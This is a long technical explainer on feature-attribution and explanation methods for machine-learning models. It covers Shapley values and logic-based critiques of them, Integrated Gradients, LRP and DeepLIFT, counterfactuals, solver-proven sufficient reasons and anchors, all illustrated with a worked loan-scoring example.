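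*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that neither choice is right in general and that users should decide whether they want their attributions to be true to the model or to the data. Each choice also has technical weaknesses. Filling in independently creates off-distribution inputs, such as an applicant with a late fee and no missed payment. If a neural network behaves strangely on these impossible applicants, that behaviour affects the explanations for real ones. Conditioning avoids such inputs, but it can't distinguish between models that differ only on them. A model that outputs a, one that outputs b and one that outputs their average agree on every real applicant, and conditioning gives 0.25 to each feature in all three cases. Conditioning also requires estimating how the absent features vary given every possible group of known ones, which is hard with limited data.

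Independent filling-in is more faithful in the late-fee example because the model never reads the fee. The better choice is less clear for a model that reads both columns, because no one could tell from real applicants which column it relies on.

A third approach takes account of causes in the world as well as in the model. Missing a payment causes a late fee, but charging the fee doesn't cause a missed payment. For a model that uses only the fee, this approach gives 0.25 to each feature, because a missed payment causes the fee. For the model that uses only the payment, it gives the fee zero. The user must supply the causal relations among the features. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* notes that independent filling-in is the special case in which the inputs don't affect one another.

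### Irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones

A more radical criticism applies even when the features are independent and the computation is exact. In a series of papers beginning with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva compared Shapley values with a definition of relevance taken from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would become insufficient if any of its features were removed.

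Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, describe a function of four yes-or-no features that behaves like an alarm. The alarm sounds when it is switched on and exactly one of its three sensors is triggered. When it is on and no sensor is triggered, it is silent. The sensors alone guarantee that silence, whether or not the alarm is on, so the switch is irrelevant. Yet the switch has a Shapley value of 0.17, the largest of the four, while each sensor has −0.12.

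This happens because the calculation averages over cases in which some features are unknown. If nothing is known about the sensors, learning that the alarm is on doubles the chance that it is sounding, from 3/16 to 3/8. The switch gets credit for that rise even though it makes no difference once the sensors are known to be quiet.

A relevant feature can also have a Shapley value of 0. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives an example with two features. The model outputs 1 whenever the first feature is 1. Otherwise, it outputs 1.5 if the second feature is 1 and −0.5 if it is 0. For the input (1, 1), the first feature alone guarantees the output of 1. Adding it first raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, and adding it second lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. These effects cancel, so the first feature's Shapley value is 0, while the second's is 0.25.

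To find out how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of them, at least one input had an irrelevant feature that outranked a relevant one. But each function has 16 inputs, and about 10% of all inputs had this problem. For about 0.16% of inputs, an irrelevant feature ranked above all the others, as in the alarm example. The figures give equal weight to every function and input, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in models trained on real data.

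Later papers extended the result. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for every number of features from four upwards, there are functions in which a relevant feature gets a Shapley value of 0 and an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero value. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes similar cases in models with continuous inputs and outputs.

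An example in the magazine version, *Explainability is Not a Game*, shows how much Shapley values can depend on cases far from the one being explained. A college's model predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up, and it predicts one for every honours student. For one honours student, honours status has a Shapley value of 0 and field of study has −0.5. If the predictions for arts students without honours change from 4 and 7 to 2 and 3, honours status becomes her most important feature, even though the predictions for honours students stay the same. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) treats this sensitivity to distant cases as a general limit of such methods.

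How damaging the counterexamples are depends on what "influence" means. Marques-Silva and Huang cite an early claim about Shapley values in machine learning, that a feature with no influence on a prediction gets 0. The claim is false if influence means helping to guarantee this prediction, but true if it means changing the average output for at least one group of known features, as the alarm's switch does. The counterexamples are consistent with Shapley's mathematics, but they show that a reader can't take a high value to mean that the feature mattered to this prediction, which is how people commonly read SHAP charts.

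The critics argue that these cases matter. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports misleading values for publicly available classifiers too, and challenges defenders to identify families of models for which such values provably can't occur. But the critics have changed their view of the cause. In 2023, they called the whole concept of Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". In 2024, Létoffé and colleagues blamed only the value function, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) likewise kept Shapley's formula.

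### A value function based on guarantees

The proposed replacement gives a group of features the value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it does not. When features are added one at a time, each feature's Shapley value is the share of possible orders in which the prediction becomes guaranteed when that feature is added. A feature gets 0 exactly when it is irrelevant, so the earlier counterexamples cannot occur.

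In the loan model, either the missed payment or the debt is enough to guarantee a refusal, whatever else is true of the applicant. Whichever of the two is added first completes the guarantee, so each gets 0.5 and the short history gets 0, which is a sensible account of the decision. But if the lender wants to explain the score of 0.9 to within 0.1, a guarantee requires the short history and one of the other two problems. The short history completes it in four of the six orders and gets 2/3, while the others get 1/6 each. The new value function avoids averages over distant applicants, but its user must decide how large a change in the output counts, and here that choice moves the short history from last to first in the ranking.

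The new values are also harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that the task is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist, even for a class of logical circuits whose ordinary Shapley values are quick to compute. As a faster compromise, they suggest running the standard SHAP software on a modified model that outputs only whether the prediction stays the same. On six small decision trees from their earlier counterexamples, standard SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, and the compromise never did. However, the compromise is not guaranteed to work, because ordinary Shapley values can mislead for yes-or-no models too.

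*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) proposes three scores that combine all the smallest sufficient sets for a prediction. Two of the scores are based on measures of voting power. The paper reports that the scores can expose biases that SHAP and LIME miss.

The 2026 overview by Létoffé and colleagues compares SHAP with nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the guarantee-based values by sampling. For large models, nuSHAP checks a guarantee only against a sample of cases, so an unsampled case could break it. The overview reports "essentially no correlation" between the two tools' rankings, but its figures are more mixed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap of the top five features ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a dataset of iris flower measurements, which has only four features. Low overlap can't show which tool is right, because SHAP measures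 how far a feature moves the average output, while nuSHAP measures how often the feature completes a guarantee.

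## Using gradients and a path from a reference input

LIME and Kernel SHAP use only a model's scores, so one explanation can take thousands of queries. Explaining a neural network can take less computation because the network is differentiable. At almost every input, the score has a slope with respect to each feature, which is how fast the score would rise if that feature alone increased slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. Backpropagation, which developers already use in training, computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the network. However, the user needs access to the network itself, not just its outputs. Gradients also don't help explain decision trees, because their scores change in jumps and are flat in between.

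### Where the gradient is flat

The loan model's slopes are

∂f/∂a = 0.5(1 − b), ∂f/∂b = 0.5(1 − a), ∂f/∂c = 0.2.

At the applicant's input of (1, 1, 1), the gradient is (0, 0, 0.2). As with removing one problem at a time, slightly reducing the missed payment or the debt does not change the score while the other is fully present. Researchers call this saturation. The gradient assigns zero to both problems, although together they account for 0.5 of the 0.7 gap between her score and the reference score.

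The gradient correctly measures how a small change in an input would affect the output, but not how much that input contributed to the output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of someone who puts $100,000 into an investment that returns 1.05 times the amount invested and $1,000 into one that returns ten times the amount. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But the first produced $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000. Multiplying each slope by the amount invested gives these contributions, a method known as gradient × input. It works here because the returns are proportional to the amounts invested. It fails in the loan model because the slope is 0, which makes the product 0 whatever the input is.

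### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed collecting gradients all the way from a reference input to the actual input. Their method, Integrated Gradients, gives feature i the attribution

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt,

where x is the input and x′ is the reference input. As t goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + t(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the reference to the input. The integral is the feature's average slope along that line, and the factor in front is how far the feature moved.

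On the path from the reference (0, 0, 0) to the loan applicant, the point at stage t is (t, t, t). The slope for the missed payment is 0.5(1 − t), which falls steadily from 0.5 to 0 and averages 0.25. The slope for the debt has the same average, and the slope for the short history is always 0.2. Each feature changes by 1, so the attributions equal the average slopes of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2.

The attributions add up to the gap of 0.7, and they add up to the corresponding gap for any differentiable model. In each small step along the line, the score changes by the sum of every feature's slope times its movement. Adding up these products over all the steps gives the total change in the score, and adding them up separately for each feature gives that feature's attribution.

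For a real network, software replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m.

With one step, this sum uses only the gradient at the applicant's input and returns 0, 0 and 0.2. With 20 steps it returns 0.2375, 0.2375 and 0.2, which total 0.675. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct figure, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to compare the total with the actual change in the output and add steps if the two differ. The comparison catches arithmetic errors, but it can't show whether the credit went to the right features.

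The method has exposed at least one network fault that researchers could confirm independently. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target, several atoms received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. The researchers then examined the network's design and found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so atoms of the same type with the same numbers of each kind of bond always contributed equally.

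### The reference input decides the answer

Suppose we compare the applicant with someone who has high debt and no other problem. That reference input, (0, 1, 0), scores 0.7. The debt doesn't change along the line, so it gets 0. The missed payment changes, but its slope is 0 throughout because the debt is always present, so it also gets 0. The short history gets 0.2, which is the entire gap between 0.7 and 0.9.

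| Reference input | Its score | Missed payment (a) | High debt (b) | Short history (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no problems (0, 0, 0) | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| high debt only (0, 1, 0) | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| short history only (0, 0, 1) | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| halfway on everything (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.675 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.1 |

Each row correctly explains a different gap. The second row would be useless in the lender's letter, because the lender would refuse the reference applicant too.

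Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference input that scores close to zero, so that the attributions divide up the prediction itself. They add that the reference should contain no signal. Someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until a network gave it a score of zero for "elephant", but attributions measured from that image would partly describe the alterations. For images they use an all-black image, and for text they use zeros in place of the numbers that represent each word. The zeros don't correspond to any word, but the researchers justify them by noting that training tends to give unimportant words small numbers. Users can check the output at the reference, as *WOMBAT* (2026) does for a set of networks that detect patterns in molecules. All of those networks predict "no pattern" when every input is zero.

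A black reference can hide the importance of black pixels, even if the model gives it a low score. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that a black pixel doesn't differ from a black reference, so its attribution is 0 however the network uses it. If a network recognises a blackbird by its black plumage, the explanation can't show this. A white reference has the same problem with white pixels, and one remedy is to average the results from both. Black references are still used, for example in *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), which explains image models.

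An average input as the reference shows what distinguishes this case from the average of the data, but that average may not resemble any real input. The average of a large collection of photographs is a uniform grey, as Sarpong and Commey note. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that the average state of a weather or climate system may never occur, and suggests alternatives such as the usual conditions for the day or a reference forecast. With a blurred copy of the image as the reference, the attributions describe what the fine detail adds to the coarse colours and shapes. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) tries two references for recordings of brain activity. One is all zeros, representing no signal. The other is random noise with the same mean and variance as the training data, which keeps the overall level of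 activity but destroys its pattern over time.

Expected Gradients avoids choosing a single reference by averaging the attributions over many real cases. *FRInGe* (2026), which reviews such methods, cites work in particle physics where averaging over background events gave more meaningful attributions than a zero reference. Averaging the attributions can give a different result from using the average case as the reference. Suppose half of a lender's applicants have both a missed payment and high debt, and the other half have neither. Half of each group also has a short history. The average applicant is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which matches no real applicant. With that reference, the missed payment and the debt get 0.0625 each, less than the short history's 0.1. If we use real applicants as references instead, the missed payment and the debt each get 0 from the half who already have both problems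 and 0.25 from the other half. They average 0.125 each, so they now rank above the short history.

### The path between the two inputs

The path from the reference to the input doesn't have to be straight. Each row of the earlier table of orders corresponds to a path that changes one feature at a time, and Shapley values with a single reference input are averages over such paths. Integrated Gradients instead changes all the features together, as does the Aumann–Shapley method from economics, which divides the cost of a project among the people it serves.

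The two methods agree on the loan model because its only interaction is the product of a and b, which both methods split equally between the two features. They can disagree on other models. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two features, with the input (1, 3) and the reference (0, 0). Along the straight line from the reference to the input, the first feature is always the smaller one, so Integrated Gradients gives it credit for the whole output of 1. Shapley values give each feature 0.5, because neither can raise the output until the other is present. Sundararajan and colleagues conclude that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective".

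Integrated Gradients also depends on how the model behaves between the cases that matter to a lender. If we replaced a + b − ab in the loan model with the larger of a and b, all eight applicants in the original table would keep their scores and Shapley values. But Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, show that Integrated Gradients is undefined for such a function when the two features stay equal along the line, because the function has a crease there and its slope is undefined. If the debt were 0.99 and the missed payment 1, the missed payment would get the whole 0.5. If those values were swapped, the debt would get it all. Lundstrom and colleagues identify a common class of networks in which the attributions can be this sensitive to tiny changes in the input.

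For images, the straight line runs through off-distribution inputs, such as a photograph at a tenth of its brightness, and erratic gradients there affect the explanation. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a path that introduces the image's main shapes first and its fine texture later, which gives cleaner maps. They acknowledge that neither this way of choosing a path nor the straight line guarantees faithful attributions.

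### What the axioms establish

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find an experiment that distinguished a bad explanation from a badly behaved model or from the effects of altering the data. They wanted an attribution method to have these properties:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the reference differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. A feature that the function doesn't depend on gets 0.
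- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however they compute it.
- Completeness: the attributions add up to the prediction minus the output at the reference.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the reference, they get equal attributions.

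Plain gradients fail the sensitivity test. The paper's example is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with 0. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, so the gradient at x = 2 is 0. Integrated Gradients, applied from x = 0 to x = 2, gives x an attribution of 1.

The paper also claimed that only path methods, which add up gradients along some path, satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the second half of sensitivity. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that this is false for neural networks, because the claim relied on a cost-sharing theorem which assumes that costs never fall as demand rises and that nobody's share is negative. Without those assumptions, a path can double back. In the loan model, we could add the missed payment, add the debt, remove the missed payment, remove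 the debt and only then follow the straight line. The attributions become 0.75, −0.25 and 0.2. They still add up to 0.7, but the negative one implies that high debt lowered the score, which it never does in this model.

Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such results by adding an axiom that no attribution may be negative if moving features towards their input values never lowers the output. The remaining methods average attributions over paths on which no feature reverses direction. They include Shapley values with a single reference, so these axioms don't single out Integrated Gradients.

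Symmetry was supposed to select the straight line from all single paths. Lerma and Lucas found in 2021 that it doesn't, because a path can satisfy symmetry if it is straight whenever the two features have equal values, even if it bends whenever they don't. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn rule out such paths by also requiring that attributions stay the same when a feature's units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. They also prove other characterisations, one of which assumes that if the output depends only on the sum of the features, each feature gets credit in proportion to its size. They admit that this assumption is easier to defend for investors sharing a profit than for features of a model.

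These theorems show which assumptions lead to Integrated Gradients, but as Sarpong and Commey observe, they fix the class of methods in advance. Some apply only to single paths, and even the broadest apply only to explanations that give each feature one number relative to a given reference. None of them determines the reference, and changing the reference alone changed the ranking in the loan model. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that there is a single best attribution method.

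### SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM

Gradient maps of photographs often look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest that the slopes fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person. Their method adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient and averages the results over many noisy copies:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ ∇f(x + noise).

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" recommends noise of about 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and reports little further change beyond 50 noisy copies of the image. In 200 randomly chosen images, the researchers found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. But they judged the maps by eye, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, and they acknowledged that the speckles in plain gradient maps might be a faithful picture of what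 the network does.

Averaging gradients over noisy copies gives the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, so SmoothGrad explains a slightly different function. SmoothGrad doesn't fix saturation in the loan model, because noise in the debt makes the slope for the missed payment positive as often as negative, and the average is still 0. Some versions drop the signs before averaging. With noise of 0.1, the missed payment and the debt would then get about 0.04 each, but that number depends on the amount of noise as much as on the model.

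Grad-CAM produces smoother maps by working with larger regions. A convolutional network, the standard design for images before transformers, turns a picture into a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each of which records where some learned pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* (2016) takes the last such stack and computes

map = ReLU(Σ αₖAₖ),

where Aₖ is the k-th feature map and αₖ is the average slope of the class score over all positions in it. ReLU removes negative values, and software enlarges the result to cover the picture. The map shows roughly where the evidence for a class is, but it doesn't divide the score among pixels, so it lacks completeness. The averaging can also hide evidence. If a pattern counts for the class on the left of the picture and equally against it on the right, its average slope is 0 and it disappears from the map. HiResCAM, a later variant described by Sarpong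 and Commey, avoids this by multiplying slopes and feature maps position by position.

### Passing the score back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced for image classifiers, starts with the output score and divides it among the units of the layer below. Each unit's share is proportional to what it contributed:

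Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ.

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j in the upper layer, and zᵢⱼ is the activation of unit i times the weight of its connection to j. If j has a relevance of 0.8 and the two units feeding into it have zᵢⱼ values of 3 and 1, they receive relevance of 0.6 and 0.2. The process repeats layer by layer until it reaches the input. Ideally the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, which is called conservation. A common variant, the ε-rule, adds a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero.

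DeepLIFT, from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), also works backwards, but compares each unit's activation with its activation at a reference input. At each nonlinear step, it replaces the slope with the change in the step's output divided by the change in its input. In the earlier example, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 0.5, although the slope at −1 is 0. DeepLIFT gives x an attribution of 1, the same as Integrated Gradients, after a single backward pass.

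The three backward methods are closely related. Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP with the ε-rule is the same as gradient × input when all the network's nonlinear steps are ReLUs and ε is negligible. This is because ReLU(z)/z equals the slope of ReLU, which is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) derives the same result in a different way. The ε-rule also matches DeepLIFT with a zero reference if the network has no bias terms (constants added within a layer) and each nonlinear step turns 0 into 0. For a linear model, all these methods agree with Integrated Gradients if the reference is zero.

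The ε-rule can therefore have the same saturation problem as gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues credited LRP with avoiding this problem, but for 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the ε-rule assigns x zero relevance. The whole score of 1 goes to the constant, so conservation holds only if the constant's share is included in the total.

DeepLIFT and LRP can also each give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues compare ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) with ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)), which are equal for every input. At (3, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network and 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. This example contradicts Sarpong and Commey, who list DeepLIFT and LRP as implementation-invariant under standard rules. Whether implementation invariance matters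 depends on what the explanation is for. A loan applicant has no reason to care how the lender's engineers implemented the model, but someone studying the network's internal steps might.

In experiments by Ancona and colleagues, DeepLIFT was usually a good and faster approximation of Integrated Gradients. The approximation was poor in networks that multiply features together, where DeepLIFT loses completeness. The loan model also multiplies features, in its term ab. If we apply their version of DeepLIFT directly to the formula, there is no single-input nonlinear step to replace, so the attributions are again 0, 0 and 0.2.

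Multiplication is also an obstacle in transformers, the networks behind large language models. They multiply attention weights, which set how much each part of the text contributes, by numbers that represent those parts. They also rescale activations in normalisation layers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that LRP needed new rules for both operations, and that some early versions left out the blocks between the attention layers. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used an adapted form of LRP to measure the relevance of attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, but did not trace relevance back to the input words.

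AttnLRP (2024) provides LRP rules for whole transformers. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses these rules during text generation to reduce statements that the model's input doesn't support. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) makes LRP easier to apply to new designs by following the record of operations that software already keeps for computing gradients. Simpler gradient methods, such as GAE, are still in use. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) criticises GAE for using only the final input, and notes that the gradient method is equivalent to Integrated Gradients with a single step and an all-zero reference. The newer propagation rules avoid this single-step shortcut, but conservation alone can't justify them, because the total relevance stays the same however it is divided between two multiplied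 numbers.

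## Explaining by changed inputs, sufficient reasons and training examples

Feature attributions give every feature a number, and the loan applicant's numbers changed with the kernel width, the value function and the reference input. Other types of explanation are narrower and easier to check. A counterfactual explanation is a change to the input that would have altered the outcome. A sufficient reason is a small set of features whose values guarantee the outcome. Training-data attribution is used to look for the training examples that led to the outcome.

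### Finding the nearest input with a different outcome

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations for people affected by automated decisions, who may want to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. To find a counterfactual, we keep the trained model fixed and search for a new input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here y′ is the target score, and the first term penalises any difference between it and the model's score for x′. The second term is the distance from x′ to the original input x. The weight λ sets how much the first term counts relative to the second. The software solves for x′, then raises λ and solves again until the model's score is close enough to y′.

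The search usually follows gradients, so saturation can stop it. At the loan applicant's input, the score has a nonzero slope only for the short history, so a search that starts there can only reduce that feature, and the score falls no lower than 0.7. Wachter and colleagues start each run from different random values and keep the best result. They also suggest showing people several solutions.

The choice of distance matters a great deal. Wachter and colleagues recommend

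d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of feature k from its median in the data. Dividing by it makes changes cheaper in features that vary widely. Adding up absolute differences, rather than squared ones, tends to produce sparse solutions, in which only a few features change.

In the loan model with on/off features, no single change reverses the refusal. Removing the missed payment and the debt together lowers the score to 0.4, and the lender grants the loan. If the features can take any value from 0 to 1, the nearest change depends on the distance:

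| Distance | Missed payment (a) | High debt (b) | Short history (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| squared differences | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| absolute differences | 0.106 | 0.106 | 1 |
| absolute, missed payment twice as variable as the others | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| absolute, debt twice as variable as the others | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

All four rows are true statements about the model. Each scores 0.5, so the applicant would get the loan by doing slightly better than any one of them. Squared differences spread the change over all three features, while absolute differences leave the short history unchanged. The last two rows differ only in how much other applicants vary, yet in one she would clear her payment record completely and in the other she would clear her debt.

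Wachter and colleagues found similar effects in a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. They searched for changes to these inputs that would give each of five students an average prediction. When they measured distance by plain squared differences, the results included grade-point averages of 8.4 and −1.6, because grade-point average has a small range and changing it added little to the distance. The search also gave race, recorded as 0 or 1, fractional and negative values until the researchers restricted it to those two values. With the recommended distance, the grade-point averages stayed the same and the exam scores changed.

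### True advice that nobody can follow

A counterfactual is faithful if the model gives the new outcome for the changed input, and anyone with access to the model can check this with one query. It is harder to check that no closer input gives the same outcome. Even a faithful counterfactual describes only part of the model's behaviour. For example, the counterfactual based on absolute differences doesn't change the loan applicant's short history, although a short history adds 0.2 to every applicant's score.

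The same limit applies to audits for discrimination. For both Black students in the law school example, the counterfactual changed their race as well as their exam score. One of them would have had an average prediction if they had been white and had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam. The student can't act on this, but it is strong evidence that the network's treatment of that student depends on race. The white students' counterfactuals left race unchanged, but Wachter and colleagues point out that this doesn't show race was irrelevant to their predictions.

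A search can exclude changes that a person can't make, but then there may be nothing left to recommend. The loan applicant can pay down her debt but can't undo a missed payment. With the missed payment fixed at 1, the score is 0.7 + 0.2c, so no change in her debt or credit history will get her the loan. She would probably rather know this than receive a counterfactual in which she never missed the payment.

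Other changes are impossible because features depend on one another. The search treats features as independent, so it could produce a counterfactual that removes a late fee but keeps the missed payment that caused it. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reviews the main algorithms and concludes that they lack a causal basis and can therefore give people misleading explanations. Wachter and colleagues had already accepted this limitation, arguing that accurate causal models are very hard to build and to explain to the public, and that people don't need them to check their records for errors. This defence is reasonable for someone who wants to know whether a wrong entry affected the decision, but it doesn't help someone who plans to change her circumstances, because changing one feature may change others.

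Images present a more basic problem, because a tiny change to the pixels, invisible to a person, can often switch a network's label. The nearest counterfactual may therefore look identical to the original. Wachter and colleagues note that such altered images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. They conclude that a counterfactual should be a possible input as well as a close one, and that counterfactuals were not yet reliable explanations for photographs.

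### Sufficient reasons and why every reversal must touch them

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) describes sufficient reasons as answers to "why?" and counterfactuals as answers to "why not?". Researchers who use logic call a sufficient reason an abductive explanation. All the features together are always sufficient, so the useful sets are the minimal ones, which stop being sufficient if any feature is removed.

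The loan applicant's refusal has two minimal sufficient reasons, {a} and {b}, because either problem alone keeps the score at 0.7 or more. The set {c} is not sufficient, because the score can fall to 0.4 when only c is held fixed. The only minimal set of features that can reverse the decision if changed is {a, b}.

Any change that reverses a decision must alter at least one feature in every sufficient reason, because the features in a sufficient reason guarantee the decision whatever happens to the rest. A change that gets the applicant her loan must therefore alter both her missed payment and her debt. Conversely, a set that includes at least one feature from every possible reversing change is sufficient, because fixing those features blocks all such changes. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) states the general result that the minimal sets of one kind are exactly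 the minimal sets that share a feature with every set of the other kind.

Marques-Silva's own example has the opposite pattern. A list of rules classifies an animal as a dolphin or not:

1. If it has gills, it is not a dolphin.
2. Otherwise, if it has many teeth, it is.
3. Otherwise, if its length is 4, it is not.
4. Otherwise, it is.

The rules classify an animal of length 5 with no gills and few teeth as a "dolphin". The only minimal sufficient reason is the absence of gills together with the length, and changing either one alone can reverse the answer. The rules also check the number of teeth, but this isn't part of the reason, because many teeth would also have led to "dolphin". The sequence of checks that leads to a result can therefore be much longer than the reason for it. Marques-Silva uses such redundancy to argue that even models people consider readable need formal explanations.

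Researchers also use this relationship to save computation. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), collecting reversing changes and working out the smallest sufficient reason from them is often faster than searching for that reason directly. For decision trees with yes-or-no features, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that an algorithm can list all minimal reversing changes in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the tree and the number of features.

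### Proving sufficiency with solvers

For a model with eight possible inputs, we can check sufficiency with a table. For larger models, researchers translate the model into logical or numerical constraints and use a solver to check whether changing only the other features can change the prediction. If the solver proves that it can't, the chosen features are sufficient.

The usual procedure starts with all the features fixed and frees them one at a time. In the loan model, we can free the short history first, because the applicant's other problems keep the score at 0.7 or more. We can then free the missed payment, because the debt still guarantees a refusal. We can't free the debt as well, so the result is {b}. If we had tried to free the debt before the missed payment, the result would have been {a}. Both answers are correct, and the lender's letter would name whichever of these two features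 we tried later.

Freeing several features at once would be faster, but checking each one individually doesn't show that they can be freed together. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) prove in *FAME* that two features can each be irrelevant alone but critical together, as the missed payment and the debt are. Their method calculates an upper limit on the combined effect of a group of features, and frees the group if an effect that large couldn't change the prediction. The features left fixed are always sufficient, but some may be unnecessary because the limit can overestimate the effect.

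For neural networks, the guarantee usually covers only small changes. In Boumazouza and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, the chosen pixels determine the prediction only if no other pixel changes by more than 0.05. This is much weaker than a guarantee that holds for any values of the other pixels. On one convolutional network, their full procedure produced explanations of 114 pixels on average in 34 seconds, compared with 160 pixels in 57 seconds for an earlier method, VeriX+. On one of the four networks they tested, however, their explanations were slightly larger than VeriX+'s. They also report the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper image network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

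Network size is still the main obstacle. Common networks contain units that behave in one of two ways depending on their input, and in the worst case a solver has to consider every combination. Twenty such units have about a million combinations, and adding a unit doubles that number. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports that provably minimal explanations are hard to compute for networks with more than tens of these units. Marques-Silva is more optimistic about solvers in general because they routinely handle logical formulas with millions of variables, but his successes are mostly with models such as decision trees and random forests.

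De Palma and colleagues tested a network with 230,000 units. For CIFAR-10, a standard explanation took more than seven hours per image and contained about 731 features on average. The solver ran out of time on every one, so it never showed that any was necessary. They therefore propose sorting features into three groups: those that provably can't change the prediction, those for which the solver found a change that alters the prediction, and unknowns. This took under two hours per image and put 467 features in the second group and 266 in the third. The averages come from only three images.

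These results are faithful in a strong sense, because a proof covers every input in the permitted range, including those that no test would have tried. But a reader can do little with a list of 731 features. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that, in general, an explanation can be correct yet too coarse to provide any insight.

### Anchors: sufficient most of the time

Ribeiro and colleagues avoid solvers by relaxing the guarantee. Their rules, called anchors, can fail for a few altered inputs. An anchor's precision is the share of altered inputs satisfying the rule that get the original prediction, and its coverage is the share of all altered inputs that satisfy the rule. The method looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those with a precision of at least 0.95.

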